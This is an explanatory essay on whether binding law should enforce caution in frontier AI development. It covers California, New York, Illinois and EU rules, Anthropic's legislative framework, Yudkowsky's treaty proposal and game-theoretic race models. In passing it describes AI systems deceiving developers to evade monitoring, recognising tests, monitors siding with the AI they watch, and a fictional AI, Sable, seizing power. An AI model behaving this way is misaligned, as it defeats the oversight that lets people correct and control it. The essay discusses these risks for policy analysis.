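# Arguments for and against relying on political intervention to enforce caution in frontier AI development

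## What the dispute is about and which rules already bind developers

Frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete to build systems that could transform the economy, and some of their leaders warn that the same systems could cause a catastrophe. Caution means testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and holding it back if the tests go badly. These precautions take time and money that a rival may choose not to spend. The dispute is over whether governments should enforce caution through binding law, or whether that should fall to some mixture of the companies themselves, technical researchers, courts, insurers and private auditors.

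### What the developers say they are building

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the goal as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it is likely to arrive if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws describe the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more computing power to build them. He compares the effects with those of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and of the industrial revolution on the economy. AI with effects on that scale is usually called transformative AI.

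Amodei names four dangers. The first is that models can find and exploit flaws in software, which puts banks, power grids and other infrastructure at risk. He treats this danger as already here and cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model as proof. The second is that models may soon help people make biological weapons. The third is that developers may lose control of AI systems, which would act against their wishes without anyone being able to reliably stop or correct them. The fourth is that AI systems may take over AI research, which could speed up the other three.

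Others had published much of Amodei's list before his essay, which matters because a chief executive has reasons to talk up the product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, lists dangerous capabilities such as enabling non-experts to design biological or chemical weapons, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. It also lists personalised disinformation, which Amodei leaves out, but not automated research, which he includes. At the time, Anderljung and colleagues judged that no deployed model yet had capabilities this severe. Amodei claims that this is no longer true, at least for cyberattacks.

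### Law and the other levers

Political intervention means binding action by a state or by treaty, such as laws, licences, bans and penalties. Companies must comply or face a sanction, even if they would rather not. Other ways of encouraging caution cannot compel companies in this way, or can do so only in part.

The rules already in widest use are companies' own policies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any statute required it, although not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A framework sets out which abilities the company would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Without a statute behind it, a framework is a voluntary commitment, and the company faces no legal penalty for breaking it.

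Technical safety research works on the models rather than the companies, looking for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, detect dangerous abilities and monitor a model in use. Liability lets someone harmed by a model sue its developer, and the prospect of damages gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. A successful claim needs a victim who can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay, conditions that are hard to meet when the harm is a catastrophe. An insurer that covers such damages can charge a careless developer more or refuse cover. Private auditors check a developer's practices under contract and report to its board, its customers or the public.

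The line between political intervention and its alternatives is blurry. Courts are part of the state, but ordinary liability law does not specify precautions in advance, so it makes sense to count it separately from a statute that does. Governments can also compel developers to buy insurance or hire auditors, in which case private firms do the work but the requirement is political. Amodei proposes a similar "regulatory markets" approach, in which private organisations test models under government authorisation and inspection.

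### Three meanings of "main lever"

Someone who calls political intervention the main lever for caution could mean that it is necessary, because the other levers would fail or fall well short without binding law. They could mean that it is sufficient, because good law would make developers careful enough even if nothing else improved. Or they could mean that it is the best use of additional effort, so that another million dollars, or another year of a capable person's work, would produce more caution if spent on legislation than if spent on work inside a laboratory.

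Anderljung and colleagues show how someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. On their account, law is necessary but not sufficient. They think self-regulation is unlikely to protect the public well enough and conclude that governments will have to step in. Yet the standards they expect frontier models to need include risk assessments before training and state-of-the-art alignment techniques (methods for getting a model to do what its developers intend), and they describe such practices as nascent. A statute can require a company to use the best method available but can't ensure that the method works well.

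The claim about where the next unit of effort should go is also separate. A donor who fully agrees with that paper might still give this year's money to the researchers who build the tests, reasoning that without reliable tests regulators would be guessing when they granted licences. Once the tests exist, the same donor might switch to funding lobbying without having changed their mind about whether law is necessary.

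Most of the dispute is about whether political intervention is necessary, and evidence bears on the three claims differently. If companies act cautiously without being forced to, that counts against necessity. If legislatures are slow or easily lobbied, that counts against sufficiency, and perhaps against spending the next dollar on them, but not against necessity, because political intervention can be necessary even if it is hard to get.

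### From disclosure to prohibition

"Regulation" covers measures of very different strength, and people who agree on the word often disagree on the measure. From weak to strong, the main ones are these:

1. Disclosure. The developer must publish how it tests for severe risks and manages them.
2. Incident reports. The developer must tell an authority, by a deadline, when something has gone badly wrong.
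3. Audits. An outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised or what the law demands.
4. Test-and-block rules. Models must undergo tests for set dangers, and a government can stop or reverse a release.
5. Pacing limits. A government restricts how fast the capability of frontier models may rise, whether or not any particular model has failed a test.
6. An international ban. States agree by treaty that nobody may build systems beyond some line.

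The order reflects how much of the decision a government takes from the company, not how effective the intervention is. A well-staffed agency that can only demand reports may achieve more than an understaffed one that can block a release.

The largest step is from audits to test-and-block rules, because until then the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Amodei wants the United States to take that step, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposal, models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory third-party testing for the four dangers. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered a stricter variant, in which a developer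 would need a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

The same white paper suggested an early, mild version of pacing, a standard against large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. Amodei does not now ask for anything stronger than test-and-block rules, but he accepts that governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

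### The rules in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have enacted binding rules for frontier developers. The Californian and European rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no binding federal rules, since bills in the Senate have failed and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

| Law | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Start | Highest rung reached |
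|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports |
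| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; registration; annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Audits |
| EU AI Act (most advanced general-purpose models) | Model evaluation and adversarial testing; reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Test-and-block, without approval before release |

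All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and all three put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California passed the first, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch". An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed the requirement. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act lacked specificity, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

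The central duty in each state is to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, which makes a voluntary commitment enforceable. But the developer still writes the standard, and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks, and neither do the New York and Illinois texts.

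The definitions narrow the laws further. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". That wording seems to exclude a human hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, though this is close to the danger Amodei regards as most immediate. Automated AI research does not appear in the definition.

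Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The only clear requirement to report a near miss applies when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Regulators will therefore hear about many failures only after somebody has been hurt, unless developers report more than the law requires.

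Illinois goes furthest of the three. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state as the first to mandate "safety audits of frontier AI models". The audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are narrower than that phrase suggests. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, examines its internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but has no duty to decide whether the promised tests were good enough and no power to stop a release.

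A large developer must register, but does not need a licence, to develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The registration statement covers little beyond names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, can add further reporting and publication duties by regulation, but the Act gives it no power to forbid a model because the model is dangerous.

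A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion, although fines for separate violations add up. The European maximum fine rises with turnover. Under *Article 101*, the section on fines in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The New York and Illinois laws give injured people no new right to sue, but they leave existing rights and remedies in place.

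Of the four, only the EU AI Act goes as far as test-and-block rules. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the European Commission is reviewing the EU figure. Under *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation. Under *Article 93*, it may then "request" that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request, deliberately or through negligence, is liable to the fines above.

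The EU AI Act does not require providers to get approval before they release a model, so the Commission may be acting on a system that is already in wide use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for the enforcement ahead. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), though providers must still notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The American laws are weaker overall but more explicit about models used inside the company. They require large developers to send the state regular summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic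 risk from such use.

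## The case that only binding law can enforce caution

None of these laws forbids a company from building a more capable model than its last one. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues that nothing less than such a ban, applied in every country, will be enough. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI companies have made it their goal.

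He thinks a law covering the whole world is necessary to stop somebody from building superintelligence, because companies, researchers, courts and narrower laws can't. The Californian, New York, Illinois and European rules each cover only part of the world, so they don't meet that requirement.

### Yudkowsky's premises

The argument starts with how AI models are built. Developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Engineers usually use trial and error on machines they poorly understand. Yudkowsky thinks that approach fails here, because a method that controls a weaker system may not control a stronger one, and humanity would get no second attempt after losing control of a system able to overpower it. Tests might not reveal the danger beforehand,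 since recent models can often tell when they are being tested. He concludes that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's next premise is that little would change if a company that believed this stopped. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of the company's AI research, the researchers would go to rivals. And because Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has more orders than it can fill, any chips that Google stopped buying would go to someone else. The point about chips is the strongest, because when a scarce input limits a whole industry, one buyer's departure mostly redistributes that input. Knowledge is harder to transfer, and a runner-up may need months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

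Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to countries. If datacentres were legal only in Iceland, developers could still build superintelligence there. When politicians asked him about their proposed national ban on new datacentres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a datacentre abroad. The politicians later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

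Even if no work moved abroad, he would still want a treaty, because the harm would cross borders. If a product endangers only the customers who choose to use it, he would leave the decision to them. Cigarette smoke also harms bystanders, but cities and countries can try different rules, and people can choose where to live. Moving doesn't protect anyone from a product that kills people on the other side of the planet.

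He also denies that partial success brings partial benefit. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but he thinks closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death without preventing it.

The rule must therefore be uniform, and a state must be ready to enforce it. It must also be predictable, like tax law. People who pay their taxes know that the police won't come for them. Yudkowsky stresses predictability because someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Neither an attack on one executive nor one executive's resignation would stop the other companies. A law can reach all of them, and they can avoid its force by obeying it.

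Some governments are unlikely to apply the law predictably. A Russian reader commented under the essay that laws in Russia are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, so officials can choose whom to punish. Yudkowsky had described a well-functioning state, but his treaty would also have to work in states that function badly. The reader thought it might, because a government that can order companies about could also order them to stop.

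### Chips under supervision

The core of the proposal is that governments would collect the expensive specialised chips that train and run large models in a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision. MIRI's researchers have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles.

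The draft targets chips because they are much easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. The rules for training would depend on the number of arithmetic operations:

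| Operations used in training | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report, prior approval and monitoring by inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The American state laws apply only to training runs above 10^26 operations, while the treaty would prohibit runs a hundredth that size. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would therefore prohibit training new models of a size that companies have already trained, although people could keep using the existing ones.

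A limit on training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes a prohibited run of 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 10^22 is the level where monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training methods and chips, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

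An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect facilities and pause training runs it considered dangerous. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. If North Korea built an unmonitored datacentre and diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would want the signatories to destroy it with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He wants them to announce this in advance because he thinks wars often start when one side misreads the other's warning.

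Critics reply that a regime strong enough to stop everyone from building forbidden AI, for generations if necessary, could also crush dissent. Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments slowed for decades without a world dictatorship. Scher and colleagues add that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The nuclear comparison is sound as long as dangerous training needs thousands of costly chips. If methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. So the claim that the treaty is compatible with a free society depends heavily on its ban on research, the part that Scher and colleagues are least happy with.

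### Why one aligned system might not be enough

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), an essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues that humanity would still not be safe even if technical researchers solved alignment for a superintelligence. One safe system would not prevent someone else from building an unsafe one, by malice or by mistake.

Yudkowsky's earlier answer was a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would do something drastic to stop all others, such as melting the world's graphics chips. The essay observes that the leading laboratories don't appear to plan such an act and instead favour rules that keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. But a government that could keep it from almost everyone could also keep it from the laboratories, and for as long as it did, nobody would need to solve alignment to avoid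 extinction. The essay concludes that people who want to reduce extinction risk should work on regulation and leave alignment to industry.

That advice is about where to put additional effort, and it doesn't follow from the claim that regulation is necessary. Alignment research affects how long a ban has to last. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting theirs once alignment researchers had years of proven success, so without such researchers the ban would have no planned end.

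A commenter disputed the premise, arguing that the owners of the first aligned AI could use it to expand research and industry so fast that no later rival could catch up. The AI could also protect them against engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation, and find software flaws before attackers did. The essay's author replied that such an expansion would frighten the public, who would rein it in, and that an AI might be able to seize power before any AI could build defences on this scale. Scher and colleagues also expect a dangerous period in some fields, even where defence eventually wins. A careful developer with a lead of several years might have time to build the defences, but a lead of a few months probably would not be enough.

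### A race between two developers

A numerical example makes it easier to examine the claim that competition defeats good intentions. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. Each can be careful or fast. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are. A fast developer wins 80% of the time against a careful rival. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. In a disaster, each developer also loses D, the harm its owners and managers would personally suffer.

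If both are careful, a developer has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and then a 50% chance of winning 100, which is worth 47.5 on average. Subtracting the expected loss from disaster gives 47.5 − 0.05D. The same calculation fills in the other cases:

| One developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 47.5 − 0.05D | 17 − 0.15D |
| Going fast | 68 − 0.15D | 37.5 − 0.25D |

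Going fast adds 20.5 to the expected prize whether the rival is careful (68 − 47.5) or fast (37.5 − 17). In both cases it also raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which subtracts 0.1D from the expected payoff. The expected payoff from going fast is therefore 20.5 − 0.1D higher than from being careful, whatever the rival does.

Let D be 100, so that a disaster hurts a developer as much as the prize would benefit it. Each developer then expects 10.5 more from going fast than from being careful, so both go fast. Each expects 12.5 instead of the 42.5 it would expect if both were careful, and the risk of disaster is 25% instead of 5%. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it. A penalty above 10.5 for going fast would lead both to be careful. Both should welcome such a penalty if it applies to both, which is one reason a chief executive might sincerely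 ask for regulation that he wouldn't adopt alone.

If the prize is worth $100 billion, the penalty has to exceed $10.5 billion, far above California's fine of $1 million per violation. The required penalty doubles if regulators catch only half of the offenders.

Once D exceeds 205, being careful is the better choice for a developer even without a law. Whether a law is needed therefore depends partly on how dangerous developers think their work is. A developer who thinks that going fast adds only two percentage points of risk, instead of ten, expects to gain 26.9 − 0.02D by going fast. When D is 100, that gain is 24.9, so a fine of 11 would not deter this developer, though it would deter one who expects ten points of added risk. Yudkowsky suspects that AI companies are full of people who see little danger, because anyone the dangers could dissuade would not have founded one. If he is right,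 the fine must be large enough to deter developers who think the added risk is small.

D also depends on how much of the damage a developer bears. If a disaster causes damage of 2,000 worldwide and the developer bears 5% of it, D is 100. Raising the developer's share to just over 10% would raise D above 205. Stricter liability is one way to do this, but it would not work for extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

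If the penalty applies to only one of the two developers, that developer becomes careful and its expected payoff falls from 12.5 to 2, while its rival's rises to 53. The bound developer then has strong reason to fight the law or move abroad. The law is unfair to that developer, but on these numbers it still cuts the risk of disaster from 25% to 15%, half the reduction that a law binding both would achieve.

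That result comes from assuming that each fast developer adds its own ten points of risk. Yudkowsky's picture is closer to one in which a single fast developer is enough to bring the risk to 25%. A developer with a fast rival would then gain 22.5 by going fast too, however large D was, because the disaster would be equally likely either way. The same thing happens in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of a race between nations, where a loss that falls equally on all players cancels out of their decisions. Fear alone would then not stop a race already under way, however frightened the developers were.

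It could prevent one from starting, though. If the risk is 25% as soon as anyone is fast, the net gain from breaking away from a careful rival is 12.5 − 0.2D, which is negative once D exceeds 62.5. Two developers who trusted each other would then both stay careful, and they would need a law mainly to reassure each that the other was not about to break away.

### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment. In its model, several teams each have a skill level and choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins,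 and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each cuts safety until the benefit of a little more speed equals the harm from the added danger. With n teams, enmity e, and skill spread evenly between 0 and μ, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ = 1 and enmity is full (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces the chance to zero.

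Besides law, merging teams and building trust also work as remedies in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest both. But the model assumes that no team regards a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. This rules out the most hopeful case in the worked example, where D is so large that developers hold back without being told to.

More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals above can see each other's skill. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that openness helps, which counters the apparent case against the disclosure laws in force today. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels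 they may either race or hold back together, and at high levels mutual restraint is stable while unconditional racing is not. The firms can sustain this restraint without a government. Over a middle range of risk, though, restraint fails if rivals can see each other's progress only after a long enough delay, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead in secret.

The two models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. A team can use information to judge when cutting corners would benefit it, but not to respond to a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating. Real developers release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to disclosure. It also counts against the "only" in Yudkowsky's title, at least for two firms that fear the disaster enough and face no newcomers.

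In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from chief executives, but the result suggests that the rivals a leading developer needs to persuade may find it hardest to match its restraint.

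All these races offer a large reward for coming first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the modelling literature for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests, when developers can also share safety tests or agree to spread extraordinary profits. The worked example is very sensitive to how strongly the race favours a fast developer. If a lone fast developer won 60% of the time instead of 80%, going fast would yield only 3.5 − 0.1D more, and any D above 35 would make the law unnecessary.

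No higher authority can fine the United States or China for breaking a treaty, so a treaty has to be in each signatory's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. Both states race if they think losing control of AI would do them little harm, and both pause if they think the harm would be great enough. Between those extremes, a pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. They judge that the room for a moratorium is limited today but growing as governments and the public become more worried. Yudkowsky's treaty therefore depends on national leaders fearing this loss of control in a way that, by his account, company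 founders do not.

### Whether a partial slowdown is worth having

A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that it dismisses local action too quickly. If Google closed its AI lab, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Several delays like this could add up, and the first places to act could make it easier for others to follow.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. A five-year worldwide pause might reduce the risk substantially, they say, but it might not be enough. Their position is softer than Yudkowsky's, because they accept that even a temporary pause has value.

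*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one company's restraint could achieve. In the main scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that limited research at all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory slowed to the same level, its rivals would slow somewhat too, and the risk would fall to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

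The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact results deserve little weight. The general pattern, that acting alone helps but much less than a rule for everyone, is more useful. The laboratory that slows down in Gan's model keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers. This matters for Yudkowsky's example of Google, because a company that shut down would release its chips for rivals to buy.

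In Gan's model, one way to end the race without a speed limit is for every laboratory to publish its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But each would be tempted to keep its best work private, so someone would probably have to enforce publication.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Six months is short for legislation, since Illinois allows a year between the start of its law and its first audits. But six months could be enough to finish a set of safety tests or repair a known weakness. Yudkowsky can dismiss such gains only because he thinks alignment is too hard for them to matter.

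### How much danger the argument needs

Kraus (2025) examines that pessimism in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Kraus thinks they have not established how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before anyone built such an AI.

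On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Developers may also be able to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such methods to fail once a model is able to kill everyone, because nobody can safely test them beyond that point. Kraus doubts that the change will be so sudden. If abilities grow gradually, lessons from weaker models may carry over to stronger ones.

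An AI that wanted power might also fail to get it. Companies could guard their models better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheaper AI systems could monitor more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the monitors might side with the AI they watch. That would require alignment to fail in many systems at once, which is possible but a further assumption.

The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus finds this implausible, and the Californian and European rules now in force support the criticism on regulation. Those rules are modest, but governments began to act without waiting for a catastrophe.

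Scher and colleagues reply that their case doesn't need near-certainty. They say even a 10% chance of extinction would be far more risk than societies accept from nuclear power or other dangerous industries. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Kraus agrees that even a small chance is arguably too high.

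A 10% risk is enough to justify large sacrifices, but it doesn't settle which policy to choose. Suppose that mandatory testing, with a power to block releases, would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and that the treaty would cut it to 1%. The case for the treaty's research ban, inspections and threat of military strikes would then rest on one percentage point of further risk reduction. If testing would only cut the risk to 9%, the case for the treaty would be much stronger. Yudkowsky holds something like the second view, because he thinks no test can show in advance that a superintelligence is safe.

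The argument from competition rests on much weaker assumptions. In the worked example, when D is zero and developers lose only the prize in a disaster, each expects 47.5 if both are careful and 37.5 if both are fast, so both still gain from a binding rule. This supports penalising developers who skip precautions, but it supports banning superintelligence only if no precaution would work, and Kraus finds that part of Yudkowsky's case unproven.

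## The case for binding rules that tighten as risks grow

Competition is a reason to bind developers by law, but it doesn't determine how strict the law should be. Amodei thinks that should depend on which dangers have appeared.

Rules written too early are likely to target the wrong risks, because regulators often lack the information they need and the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this several times in its own voluntary policies. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Amending a statute is much harder than revising a company policy.

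For that reason Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It hoped the disclosures would help legislators identify the dangers and write stricter rules targeting them. By June 2026 Amodei believed the dangers were clear enough to write such rules.

### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside Amodei's essay. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing, which would escape the heaviest duties under the state laws. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, since dangerous models may become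 cheaper to train.

Each developer would test its models for the four dangers that Amodei names. It would publish a report on those risks every six months, and a summary of its tests whenever it released a markedly more capable model or weakened its safeguards. It would also have to report any theft of a model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt, which would close one of the gaps in the state laws. It would have to report a loss of control only in the cases where those laws require it.

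Within six months of the law's passage, developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only compliance.

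Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model and offers legislators several options. Under the most extensive, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite existing safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

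Several optional limits would keep officials from using this power arbitrarily. The agency might have to seek penalties in court, and its emergency orders would lapse unless a judge upheld them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could also act only on the violations just described, not on its own view of how risky a model was. This last limit would protect a company from a politician who dislikes it, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger its own experts saw if the developer and evaluator had both missed it.

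So much depends on who the evaluators are. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses. Anthropic's framework starts with private evaluators and suggests that a government body could later supplement or replace them. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the reverse order. The government would gradually hand testing over to private firms if a healthy market developed, and would always keep the authority to step in when they failed.

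Starting with private evaluators is probably faster, because a few organisations already have experience testing frontier models. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. That requires officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, so the government would need its own expertise under either plan.

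### Aircraft certification as a model

Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works well in outline, though less well in detail. Aeroplanes are useful but can kill many people, and manufacturers accept binding tests as a condition of selling them.

The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's framework doesn't require similar approval before a developer releases a model. The developer would publish its test results at release, and the agency would act afterwards if something was wrong. This is closer to the FAA's power to ground a fleet than to its certification of new designs, and it resembles the powers that the European Commission already has.

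The FAA also sets a numerical limit, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026. For AI, the project considers letting each company run about a 1% chance per month that AI irreversibly takes power from humans. Spread evenly over the month, that is about 14,000 times the FAA's hourly limit, and the accident would be far worse. The 1% is based on what the project thinks the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and the project expects even this to be extremely difficult.

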